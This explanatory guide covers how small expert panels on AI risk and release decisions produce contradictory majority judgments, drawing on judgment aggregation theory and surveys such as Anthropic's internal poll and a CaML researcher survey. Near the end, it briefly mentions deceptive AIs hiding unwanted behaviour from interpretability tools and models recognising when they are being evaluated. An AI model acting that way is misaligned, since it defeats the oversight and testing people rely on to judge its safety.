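# How to detect contradictions in a small expert panel's judgments about AI strategy

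## What it means for a panel to contradict itself

Expert panels on AI strategy are often small, with 3 to 30 members. The members all answer the same questions about how likely a danger is, whether the safeguards against it are adequate, and what a laboratory or government should do. A panel contradicts itself when its combined answers cannot all be right. For example, a majority might support each of these claims: a new AI model is dangerous, its safeguards are too weak, nobody should release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and the developer may release this one. A reader who considers each claim separately may not notice the contradiction.

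### Who asks small panels, and why

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher on its staff. Most of its automated tests no longer helped because the models had reached the top of their scales. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about their safety.

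Researchers who model AI risk or study AI policy also work with small groups. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study meant to quantify how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. Nine agreed to take part. For *Governing rapid technological change*, a study of European AI regulation, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second.

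The main reason to ask experts rather than measure is that there is little to measure yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, turn to experts because data on many AI risks are limited and the field changes quickly. But decisions about releasing a model or passing a law still have to be made. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent for using expert judgment. Granger Morgan, an engineer who practices expert elicitation himself, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating expert judgment as a cheap replacement for doing the science.

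The panels stay small because few people know the subject and their time is expensive. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts, but to rate 24 broad categories of risk. Experts on narrow technical questions are harder to find. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that hardly anyone combines expertise in a risk domain with expertise in AI development. Each expert also has a lot of work to do. For a single type of ransomware attack, Murray and colleagues had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability. That meant 50 estimates per expert, each with an uncertainty range and a written reason, followed by a second round of the same. They estimated that the work takes weeks or months.

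### The terms

A *statement* is a sentence that panel members accept, reject, rate or give a probability to, such as "The laboratory's safeguards would stop a determined user." Statements are *linked* when the truth of some restricts the truth of others, through logic, arithmetic or a rule the panel has agreed on. "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030" and "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035" are linked because if the first is true, the second must be too.

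An *inconsistent set* is a group of statements that cannot all be true. The philosopher Christian List uses the same test in *Collective Wisdom*. An inconsistent set is *minimal* if removing any one statement makes the rest consistent. One example is the set "This model is dangerous", "No developer may release a dangerous model" and "The developer may release this model." Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. Minimal sets are useful because they contain only the statements needed to produce the conflict.

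Many awkward results are not contradictions. For example, Ojanen and colleagues found that their experts considered greater citizen participation in AI governance desirable but improbable. That may be discouraging, but both judgments can be true.

Members can answer in several forms, the simplest being yes or no. A *Likert rating* places a statement on an ordered scale, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For example, a member might give "Current safeguards are adequate" a 2 out of 5. Ojanen and colleagues used similar five-point scales to rate how likely and how desirable a policy was.

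Members can also give probabilities, which have to meet a stricter standard of consistency. Each way things could turn out is called a possible world and gets a share of a total weight of 1. The probability of a statement is the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. Probabilities are *coherent* if a single way of dividing the weight could produce all of them. For example, Murray and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the first step succeeds in every world where the attack does. An expert who gives the first step a 20% chance and the whole attack a 30% chance is therefore incoherent, because the attack can't have more weight than its first step.

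A *Delphi* study, a common way to run a panel in this field, is an anonymous survey in rounds, in which members see the panel's earlier answers and may revise their own. For example, someone who gave an AI-enabled catastrophe a 5% chance learns that most colleagues said about 20%, reads their reasons, and moves to 12% or stays at 5%. The classic version aims for consensus. Ojanen and colleagues ran a variant, the Policy Delphi, which aims to map disagreement.

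*Structured elicitation* uses a fixed protocol to collect and combine experts' quantitative judgments. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each quantity, such as the chance that an AI-assisted attacker gets through one step of an attack, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again in private.

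Whatever the form, the raw product is an *answer profile*, a table with one row per member and one column per statement. Most published results come from *item-by-item aggregation*, which reduces each column separately to a majority, a mean or a median. Sixteen answers on whether a model can replace a researcher become one line in a report, and the report no longer shows how each member answered across the statements.

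### Three things that look alike in a results table

Suppose two panels of three experts must advise on whether to release an AI model. All six experts accept that the developer should hold back the release if the model could help someone build a biological weapon and the safeguards are too weak to prevent it, and should release it otherwise.

| | Could the model help build a weapon? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Hold back the release? |
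|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| *Yes votes, Ada's panel* | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Dan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eva | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | No | No | No |
| *Yes votes, Dan's panel* | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Both panels find by majority that the model could help build a weapon, that the safeguards are too weak, and that the developer should release it anyway. Under the agreed rule, these three answers cannot all be right. This is called *collective incoherence*, and the two panels arrived at it in different ways.

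Nobody on Ada's panel has made a mistake. Ada sees both conditions met and wants to hold back. Ben trusts the safeguards and Carla thinks the model harmless, so each has a good reason to release. The conflict appears only when someone counts the votes in each column separately. This pattern comes from the study of courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is liable. Theorems extend the difficulty beyond majority voting to almost every method that treats the columns separately.

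Dan's panel has a different problem, because Dan himself has broken the rule. He thinks the model could help build a weapon and that the safeguards are too weak, but he would still release it. This is *individual incoherence*, which means that one member's answers cannot all be right.

The contradiction may not be real. Dan may have read "hold back" as "cancel for good", while Eva and Farid read it as "delay". If he favours a delay, he and Eva agree completely, and the problem is a badly worded question rather than a contradiction. He may also have ticked the wrong box. The table would look the same whether the cause was a misreading, a slip or muddled thinking.

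Such misreadings happen in serious surveys. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The published summary does not separate those who had answered a different question from those who had changed their minds. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

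Experts can read even careful definitions differently. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts separate categories for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Two experts with the same fears could put them in different categories and appear to disagree. Saeri and colleagues call disagreement that comes from misunderstood definitions "artificial", and they say one purpose of a Delphi's repeated rounds is to reduce it.

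### Why averages cannot tell them apart

The totals are 67%, 67% and 33% for both panels. A reader who sees only these totals can't tell that Ada's colleagues are all consistent and Dan is not, because that shows only in each panelist's row of answers.

Totals sometimes prove that somebody broke the rule. If all three members had said yes to the first two questions and only one had wanted to hold back, two of them must have given answers that conflict with the rule. The totals would not show which two. The full answer profile would, but somebody would still have to ask them whether they had reasoned badly or misread the question.

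Keeping the rows is also harder when membership changes. Ojanen and colleagues let new experts join for their second round to widen the range of views, so only 12 of their 29 participants answered both questionnaires. That suits a study meant to collect perspectives, but if one statement appeared in the first round and a linked statement in the second, at most 12 people could be checked for consistency between them.

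In a small panel, one person's answer can create or remove a contradiction. If Carla changes her mind about the safeguards, her panel's majority on that question flips and the contradiction disappears, even though the other two members have not changed their answers. One wrongly ticked box could also create a contradiction. In a panel of 272 with the same two-thirds majority, about 45 people would have to switch to remove the majority. Averages are also more sensitive in small panels. If one person moves from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, the average shifts by 0.44 in a nine-member panel and by less than 0.02 in a 272-member panel.

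A small panel can at least be questioned person by person. Nine experts can meet in one online workshop, and sixteen employees can each get a message. The IDEA protocol includes a discussion partly for this purpose. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes the discussion's aim as clearing up ambiguous language and sharing evidence, without requiring the experts to agree.

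The way one follows up can affect the answers, though. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, and METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Following up with everyone, or at least with some of the employees whose answers looked unremarkable, would have removed this concern.

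### Why a contradiction matters to the person who has to act

If a set of statements is inconsistent, at least one of them is false. An official who receives such a set from a panel knows the panel is wrong somewhere, but not where. List argues that an expert panel would hardly count as wise if it could not make minimally coherent judgments, even if some of them were accurate.

A more practical danger is that people on opposite sides of a decision can both quote the panel correctly. Given the results from Ada's panel, someone who wants to stop the release can cite the majorities on weapons and safeguards, and someone who wants it to go ahead can cite the majority on the release itself. The decision may then depend on which columns the organisers chose to put to a vote or print in the summary. People who did not collect the results also use them. For example, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance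 Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the findings of the 272-expert Delphi with US federal AI governance documents to look for gaps in what the documents cover.

According to *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003), a group can either follow its members' views on every issue and risk inconsistency, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule its members. Pettit thinks that groups with a job, such as public bodies with a specific brief, cannot avoid this choice for long, because their judgments accumulate. For example, an AI advisory board might decide one question in March and another in June, then find in September that those two decisions logically settle a third.

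Not everyone accepts that a group should be consistent. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock hold that only individuals choose, and that a group decision is the result of applying an agreed rule to their choices. They see no reason to expect such results to show any rational order, or to want them to. On this view, a panel is a sample of opinion. Ada's colleagues have reported what they think, column by column, and have no obligation to make the whole set consistent.

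The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) take a narrower position in *The Many as One*. In their example, two of three friends prefer a bistro to a ribs restaurant, one because the food is better and the other only because it is close. A majority thinks that quality should decide, and a majority thinks the ribs are better, but it would be bizarre to send the group out for ribs when two of them prefer the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager separate preferences, on which each person has the final word, from judgments, which can be assessed against a standard outside the person. "The safeguards are too weak" is a judgment in that sense. "The developer should hold back the release" may be partly a preference, and there the case for demanding consistency is weaker, though whoever must decide on the release still needs reasons that can all be true together.

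## Why majority results can contradict each other when every member is consistent

Ada, Ben and Carla each reasoned correctly, yet their majority answers contradicted each other. To see why, let P be "The model has crossed a capability threshold", Q be "Current safeguards are inadequate for it" and R be "Deployment should be held." The panel has agreed that R is true if P and Q are both true, and false otherwise.

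| | P | Q | R | Not R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Majority* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Ada and Ben form the majority for P, and Ada and Carla form the majority for Q. A member has a reason to accept R only if they accept both P and Q, and only Ada does. Counting votes column by column shows how large each majority is, but not how much the majorities overlap.

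With three or more conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though every member rejects the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each one, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise. In the same way, a panel on AI strategy could find by majority that every condition for a pause is met and still oppose the pause unanimously.

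### From courts to panels in general

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager came across the problem in the 1980s while studying how appeal courts decide cases. According to Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, the real cases they examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical, so they made up the simple contract case that is now the standard example. They were interested in how two reasonable procedures gave opposite verdicts. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each legal issue and the verdict is derived from those votes by applying the law. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992.

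Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group that gives reasons for its decisions can end up in the same position, and he called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. It arises whenever a majority accepts each of several statements that cannot all be true. It requires no legal doctrine, and, as List (2009) points out in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, nobody has to sort the statements into premises and conclusions.

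Mongin thinks List and Pettit's generalisation loses something by treating the legal doctrine as one more statement for the court to vote on, whereas for a judge it may be more like a command. The same question comes up with AI panels. If the rule "hold if and only if P and Q" comes from a developer's published safety policy, the panel can't outvote it. If the panel wrote the rule itself, a member who accepts P and Q but would still release the model may simply disagree with the rule.

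### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit examined whether a different way of counting could avoid the problem. They set out four conditions that a good method should meet, all modelled on majority voting, and proved that no method can meet all four.

The first, *universal domain*, requires the method to work for any combination of answers, as long as each member's own answers are consistent and complete. Organisers can't rule out awkward combinations of answers in advance. The second, *collective rationality*, requires the panel as a whole to take a side on every statement, avoid contradicting itself, and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

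*Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on who gave which answers. If Ada and Carla swapped answer sheets, the result would stay the same. *Systematicity* means that the panel's verdict on a statement depends only on members' answers to that statement, and that the same rule applies to every statement. So if exactly the same people accept P and Q, the panel must accept both or neither.

The table above is nearly enough for the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so statements with equal support must get the same verdict. P, Q and "not R" have two supporters each. If the panel accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept R, because it has to take a side on R and has rejected "not R". But R implies P, which the panel has also rejected, so this is a contradiction too.

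This extends to five, seven or more members if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not R", so the three still have equal support. In an even-numbered panel, if half the members accept R and half reject it, R and "not R" have equal support. The panel must then accept both or neither, and collective rationality forbids both outcomes.

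The argument does not depend on a threshold of one half. It applies equally to a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule or a perverse rule under which the minority wins. But it covers only yes-or-no judgments, because List and Pettit chose not to consider degrees of confidence.

Systematicity is the obvious condition to give up. Mongin sees no moral or rational case for it, only technical convenience, because it ignores what the statements mean. A panel might reasonably want more support for "This model could help kill thousands of people" than for "The test report was late." Giving up anonymity instead helps little. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that if systematicity is kept, the only methods left are dictatorships, in which the panel always adopts one fixed member's answers.

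Systematicity has two parts, which List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, calls independence and neutrality. Independence means that the panel's judgment on each statement depends only on members' answers to that statement. Neutrality means using the same standard for every statement. A panel that gives up neutrality can set a different threshold for each statement, and Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out which thresholds always give a complete and consistent result. Only one set of thresholds does so for P, Q and R. Under it, the panel accepts each statement only if every member does, so a single no rejects it. Any one member could therefore clear the model for release.

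The thresholds in Dietrich and List's own example are no more attractive. A government votes on three statements: a country has weapons of mass destruction, the government should take action against it, and the government should take action if the country has the weapons. The only thresholds that always work require a unanimous vote to find that the weapons exist but only one vote to take action. If the third statement becomes "take action if and only if the country has the weapons", no thresholds always work.

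Later theorems also rule out independence for more tightly connected statements. Suppose a chain of implications leads from each statement to every other, where each step may rely on further statements from the same list. List (2009) reviews a proof by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that only dictatorships then satisfy independence, if the method always gives a complete and consistent result, respects unanimous panels and never drops a statement because it has gained a supporter. To avoid both dictatorship and contradiction, a panel must therefore let answers to one statement affect its verdict on another, for example by voting on P and Q and deriving R.

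### Which statements are at risk

Majority voting often preserves the members' consistency. Two statements that directly contradict each other can't both win a majority on a panel of consistent members, because any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, who would have accepted both. Suppose a majority accepts "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030" and a majority rejects "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035." If the same people answered both questions, at least one person gave conflicting answers.

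Three majorities need not have a member in common. In the table, Ada and Ben accept P, Ada and Carla accept Q, and Ben and Carla accept "not R," but nobody accepts all three. Consistent members can therefore produce contradictory majorities exactly when at least one minimal inconsistent set contains three or more statements.

Any minimal inconsistent set of three or more statements can produce this result. Suppose a third of the panel accepts every statement except the first, another third accepts all but the second, and the rest accept all but the third. Each member is consistent, because removing any one statement from a minimal inconsistent set makes it consistent. Yet every statement has at least two-thirds support, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

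Very small panels with an even number of members are an exception. With two members, a majority requires both, so the results can't contradict each other. With four, a majority requires three, so each accepted statement has at most one dissenter. At least one member must then accept any three of the majority's statements, which means those three are consistent. As Dietrich and List show, a four-member panel's results can contradict each other only if some minimal inconsistent set has at least four statements. Both sizes of panel can tie, however, which leaves questions open.

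### Asking for more than a majority

The same reasoning shows that a high enough acceptance threshold prevents contradictions. Suppose the largest minimal inconsistent set has k statements, and the panel accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Then fewer than 1/k of the members reject any given accepted statement. If the accepted statements contradicted each other, they would include a minimal inconsistent set of at most k statements. The shares of members rejecting those statements would add up to less than 1, so at least one member would have accepted them all, which a consistent member can't do.

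| Largest minimal inconsistent set | Required share | Votes needed from 3 | From 9 | From 16 | From 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 statements | more than 2/3 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 statements | more than 3/4 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 23 |
| 5 statements | more than 4/5 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 25 |

Support must exceed two-thirds to rule out this pattern, since Ada's panel has exactly two-thirds support for P, Q and "not R" and still contradicts itself. Pettit once suggested that supermajorities would do better than simple majorities, noting that 70% support is enough to rule the pattern out. List (2006) replied in *When to defer to supermajority testimony* with an example of four people and four statements. In AI terms, the first three statements could be that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weak and that no fix is available, and the fourth that these three are not all true. If each person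 rejects a different statement, all four have 75% support even though they cannot all be true.

Organisers have to look for minimal inconsistent sets across the whole questionnaire because rules can combine. Suppose the panel also agrees that the developer should notify the government if and only if deployment should be held (R) and the model's weights could leak (S). Each rule links only three statements, but together the rules make P, Q, S and "The developer should not notify the government" a minimal inconsistent set of four, which raises the required share to more than three quarters. If members vote on the rules as well, the sets get even bigger.

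A long questionnaire doesn't necessarily need a high threshold. In List and Pettit's original version of the result, k was the number of statements on the ballot, so ten statements would have required more than 90% support. In the later version, k is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. If that set contains three statements, any threshold above two thirds is enough.

Adding up the shares that reject each statement is also a quick way to check published results for inconsistent members. Suppose every member of a panel answered three questions, and 90% accepted P, 60% accepted Q and 60% accepted "not R". The shares rejecting them are 10%, 40% and 40%, which add up to 90%, so at least 10% of the members must have accepted all three and broken the agreed rule.

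The drawback of a high voting threshold is that the panel leaves more questions undecided. It may even accept some statements without accepting what follows from them. If a 30-member panel requires 21 votes, and 21 members accept P and 21 accept Q, as few as 12 may accept both. The panel would then declare that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are inadequate, but it would take no position on deployment, because R would have only 12 votes and "not R" 18. List (2006) compares this to the lottery paradox, in which someone believes of each ticket that it will lose while also believing that one will win.

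The panel could add whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. According to List and Pettit, the result would still be consistent. But the 30-member panel would then recommend holding deployment against the wishes of 18 members. Only requiring unanimity guarantees that everything that follows from the accepted statements also has enough votes to be accepted, and experts seldom all agree. A high threshold also lets a small minority block any finding. That can be especially awkward on a safety question, where someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

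A panel can also settle for less than full consistency. A threshold above two thirds rules out contradictions among three or fewer statements, though larger ones may remain. List argues that a small contradiction is more blatant than one spread over many statements. A person who accepts P, Q and "not R" has made an obvious mistake, while someone whose beliefs conflict only when 1,589 of them are combined is about as consistent as a person can hope to be. For a panel with a long questionnaire, this threshold seems a sensible compromise, as long as the report doesn't present the results as fully consistent.

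### How often it happens

A consistent member can answer in four ways: accept both P and Q, only P, only Q, or neither. The rule then determines R. Three members can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of answers. A contradiction requires one member to answer like Ada, one like Ben and one like Carla, which can happen in six ways. If the four ways of answering are equally likely and members answer independently, the chance of a contradiction is 6 in 64, or about 9.4%.

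The chance rises with the size of the panel, to 14.6% for five members and 17.9% for seven, and approaches 25% in very large groups. In those groups, P and Q each win a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. R almost never wins a majority, because only about a quarter of the members accept it.

We have no reason to think that real experts are equally likely to give each set of answers. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely collective inconsistencies are under other assumptions.

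| Chance that a member accepts both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 31 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 49.8% | 99.9% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 91.0% | about 100% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 0.1% |

Small differences in these assumptions push a large group's chance of contradicting itself towards 0 or 1, but they affect a small panel much less. With three independent members, the chance is at most 22%, which it reaches when a third of experts think like Ada, a third like Ben and a third like Carla. Recruiting more members doesn't solve the problem, since in every row of the table a panel of 31 is more likely to contradict itself than a panel of three.

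*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005), the published version of the study, also considers the case where every tally, rather than every profile, is equally likely. Three members can produce 20 tallies, only one of which is contradictory, so the chance falls from 9.4% to 5%. Neither figure is an estimate for real panels.

List's 2002 paper also shows that contradictions can arise when members are trying to get the facts right. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each member has the same chance of being right about each one, independently. If that chance is between 50% and about 71%, a contradiction becomes almost certain as the group grows. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time about each condition is right about both only 49% of the time, so a large group will almost certainly reach the correct majority verdict on P and on Q but the wrong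 one on R.

This is a problem for safety panels because the danger is greatest when the model has crossed the threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. If at least one condition is false, the contradiction tends to disappear as the group grows. Where either condition alone would justify holding deployment, the problem arises instead when both are false. Adding conditions makes the problem worse. With three true conditions, members need to be right about 79% of the time for the contradiction to fade in large groups, and with ten, about 93%. In a three-member panel whose members are right 70% of the time, the chance of a contradiction is 13% with two conditions and 21% with three.

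All these figures assume that each member's views of P and Q are independent, and List warns that the results depend heavily on this. The assumption may well be false for AI, because someone who is alarmed by what a model can do may also distrust the safeguards. If 40% of experts accept both statements, 40% accept neither, 10% accept only P and 10% accept only Q, the chance of a contradiction in a three-member panel is only 2.4%.

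Real cases are scarce. List cites a study by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had voted for that combination. List calls this anecdotal. It is not quite a contradiction, since nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three propositions, but it does show that hardly anybody can support the full set of majority results.

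Majority preferences can also form a cycle, a related and better-studied problem that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 18th century. A majority may prefer a pause to licensing, a majority licensing to voluntary commitments, and a majority voluntary commitments to a pause. Such cycles seem to be rare in practice, but their rarity is little evidence of how often panels make contradictory judgments. List shows that in large groups, cycles become vanishingly rare if members are only slightly better than chance at picking the right option, while contradictory judgments become almost certain if members are only slightly better than chance at judging each of two conditions that are both true.

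### When disagreement runs along one line

Members can disagree strongly without producing a contradiction if they can be lined up in one order so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. For example, five experts might line up this way from the least worried about AI to the most worried. List and Pettit call a profile of judgments with such an order *unidimensionally aligned*.

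The expert in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, because a group that starts from one end of the row must include the middle expert to reach a majority. The majority results are therefore the middle expert's answers, and they are consistent if that expert is. With an even number of members, the panel adopts the middle two experts' answer when they agree, and the vote is tied when they don't.

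Ada, Ben and Carla can't line up in this way. Only Ada accepts R, so she would have to stand at one end. If Ben stands next to her, he separates Ada and Carla, who both accept Q. If Carla stands next to her instead, she separates Ada and Ben, who both accept P.

A panel can also avoid a contradiction without lining up. For P, Q and R, a contradiction needs at least one member of each of the three types, whatever the size of the panel. If everyone who thinks the model has crossed the threshold also wants to hold deployment, no one is of Ben's type and the majority results will be consistent. A contradiction also requires that the members who accept both P and Q outnumber those who accept neither, but fall short of a majority. Anyone who has the full answer profile can check these conditions in a minute.

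Whether the views of real panel members align is an empirical question. List (2009) suggests that expert panels may be more homogeneous than electorates, and that discussion may bring members' views closer together. But members of an AI panel often have different expertise. A biologist may be sure that a model is dangerous and assume the safeguards work, while a security engineer knows the safeguards are weak but doubts the biological danger. The biologist is like Ben and the engineer is like Carla, so a panel that recruits both for balance has two of the three types of member needed for its majority results to contradict each other.

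## Writing statements so that a contradiction can show

A contradiction can show only if the questionnaire contains every statement involved in it. If the organisers had asked Ada, Ben and Carla about the model's danger and its safeguards but not about the release, they would have reported a worried majority on each question and missed that two of the three wanted to go ahead. Nobody can work out that answer from the other two afterwards, so the organisers have to plan how the statements are linked before anyone votes.

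### Six statements about one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 and asks a panel in January whether to pause. The organisers start by writing down the decision, the premises that would justify it, and the rule connecting the two. Here the premises are that the model could help an amateur attack a hospital and that its safeguards are weak. The rule is that releasing a model with both problems would be wrong.

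Each of these becomes a separate statement. If the organisers merged them into "The model is too dangerous to release with such weak safeguards", they couldn't tell whether a member who disagreed thought the model was harmless, trusted the safeguards or rejected the rule.

| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| *Danger* | With the model's help, someone with no hacking experience could shut down a typical hospital's network within a week. |
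| *Weak safeguards* | The safeguards in place on 15 January 2027 would let through at least one in ten requests for help with such an attack. |
| *Rule* | If *Danger* and *Weak safeguards* are both true, it would be wrong to release the model before 1 June 2027. |
| *Pause* | It would be wrong to release the model before 1 June 2027. |
| *Release* | It would be acceptable to release the model before 1 June 2027. |
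| *Long pause* | It would be wrong to release the model at any time before 1 December 2027. |

The panel could reach a decision without *Release* and *Long pause*, but the organisers add them to link the statements so that a contradiction can show. Anyone who agrees with *Long pause* should also agree with *Pause*, because objecting to a release at any time before December includes objecting to one before June. *Release* reverses the wording of *Pause*, which helps to catch people who overlook a negative or agree with everything.

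A reversed statement has to be a true opposite, so that nobody can consistently reject both it and the original. "The developer should release the model" and "The developer should not release the model" fail this test, because someone who thinks either choice is fine could reject both. Organisers also have to define what agreeing with a statement means. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a 2025 forum poll, about 30 people voted on a long list of overlapping policies. They strongly supported a global pause now, but also very slow, heavily regulated progress, and a pause if AI causes a major disaster. The poll's author thought people were agreeing with any policy they considered good, even if it wasn't sufficient. On that reading the answers are consistent, but they would contradict each other if agreeing meant "This is the one policy I would choose."

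The dates and thresholds are useful because vague wording itself produces disagreement. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared a language model's answers to a policy survey with those of human respondents. Agreement was highest on specific labels, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, and lowest on abstract or overlapping ones.

Questions that look precise can still have different reference points. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two betting markets on the highest temperature in New York City. One used a weather station in Central Park and the other used LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. The study's language model and human checker both got this pair wrong.

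Each statement also needs separate boxes for "neutral" and "don't know". A member who has studied the case for *Pause* and finds it evenly balanced is neutral, which is a position that other answers might contradict. Organisers shouldn't treat "don't know" as a middle position, because it may come from a member who has never seen the safeguards. Another box, "I can't answer this as worded", lets members object to the wording.

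Finally, before polling, the organisers list the combinations of answers that are impossible.

| Impossible combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accept *Pause* and accept *Release* | They are opposites |
| Reject *Pause* and reject *Release* | One of them must be true |
| Accept *Long pause* and reject *Pause* | The longer period includes the shorter |
| Accept *Long pause* and accept *Release* | The longer period includes the shorter |
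| Accept *Danger*, *Weak safeguards* and *Rule*, but reject *Pause* | The rule requires a pause |
| Accept *Danger*, *Weak safeguards*, *Rule* and *Release* | The rule forbids the release |

Six yes-or-no answers can combine in 64 ways, and only 23 of them avoid every conflict in the table. Someone who answered at random would therefore contradict themselves about 64% of the time, but would never do so if the six statements were unlinked.

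The table has no row for members who reject *Rule*. They usually mean only that danger and weak safeguards aren't enough to settle the question, which is compatible with any view about the release. This differs from elementary logic, where denying "if A, then B" means that A is true and B is false.

Putting the rule to a vote shows who rejects it, but the largest minimal inconsistent set then has four statements instead of three, which raises the supermajority needed to guarantee consistency. If the panel has no power to change the rule, the organisers can print it at the top of the form instead.

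The organisers should list the impossible combinations before they see the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to search hardest for contradictions in the results they dislike. They can also use the list to test the wording, by asking a colleague to defend each combination. If the colleague can make sense of accepting both *Long pause* and *Release*, perhaps by counting a trial in 50 hospitals as a release in one statement but not in the other, the statements need rewording.

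Some evidence suggests that linked questions expose more incoherence than separate ones, but it comes from language models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for forecasts about shares and calculated how much a bettor could be certain of winning from the inconsistencies. Asking about two shares jointly, as well as about each one separately, raised this guaranteed profit by about 0.24% of the stake. The effect is small, and some of it may come from having more answers to compare.

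### Fourteen researchers and fourteen unlinked statements

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, asked 14 researchers to rate 14 statements privately on an 11-point scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). It then put the same statements, plus one more, to readers of an online forum and collected 1,444 votes. CaML reported each statement's mean score and standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

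The panel was most divided over whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (outcomes with astronomical amounts of suffering) is more important than work on x-risks (human extinction and comparable catastrophes). Its mean was +1.2 (standard deviation 3.2), while the forum's was −1.2. The panel was close to neutral on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings (mean +0.4, standard deviation 2.6), while 84% on the forum agreed that they will. Both groups leaned against the claim that s-risk research is on track.

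A mean and a standard deviation don't show how a panel split. A mean of +1.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2 could come from a majority of nine researchers who agree at +3 or +4 and five who disagree at −3. It could also come from a panel with no majority, where seven agree, three are at zero and four disagree.

Even the full answer profile couldn't have revealed a contradiction, because a researcher could logically accept or reject any combination of the 14 statements. For example, "Current AIs are capable of suffering" has no logical link to "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness" (eval awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). Unlinked statements are fine for what CaML mainly wanted, which was to start a discussion and see roughly where people stood.

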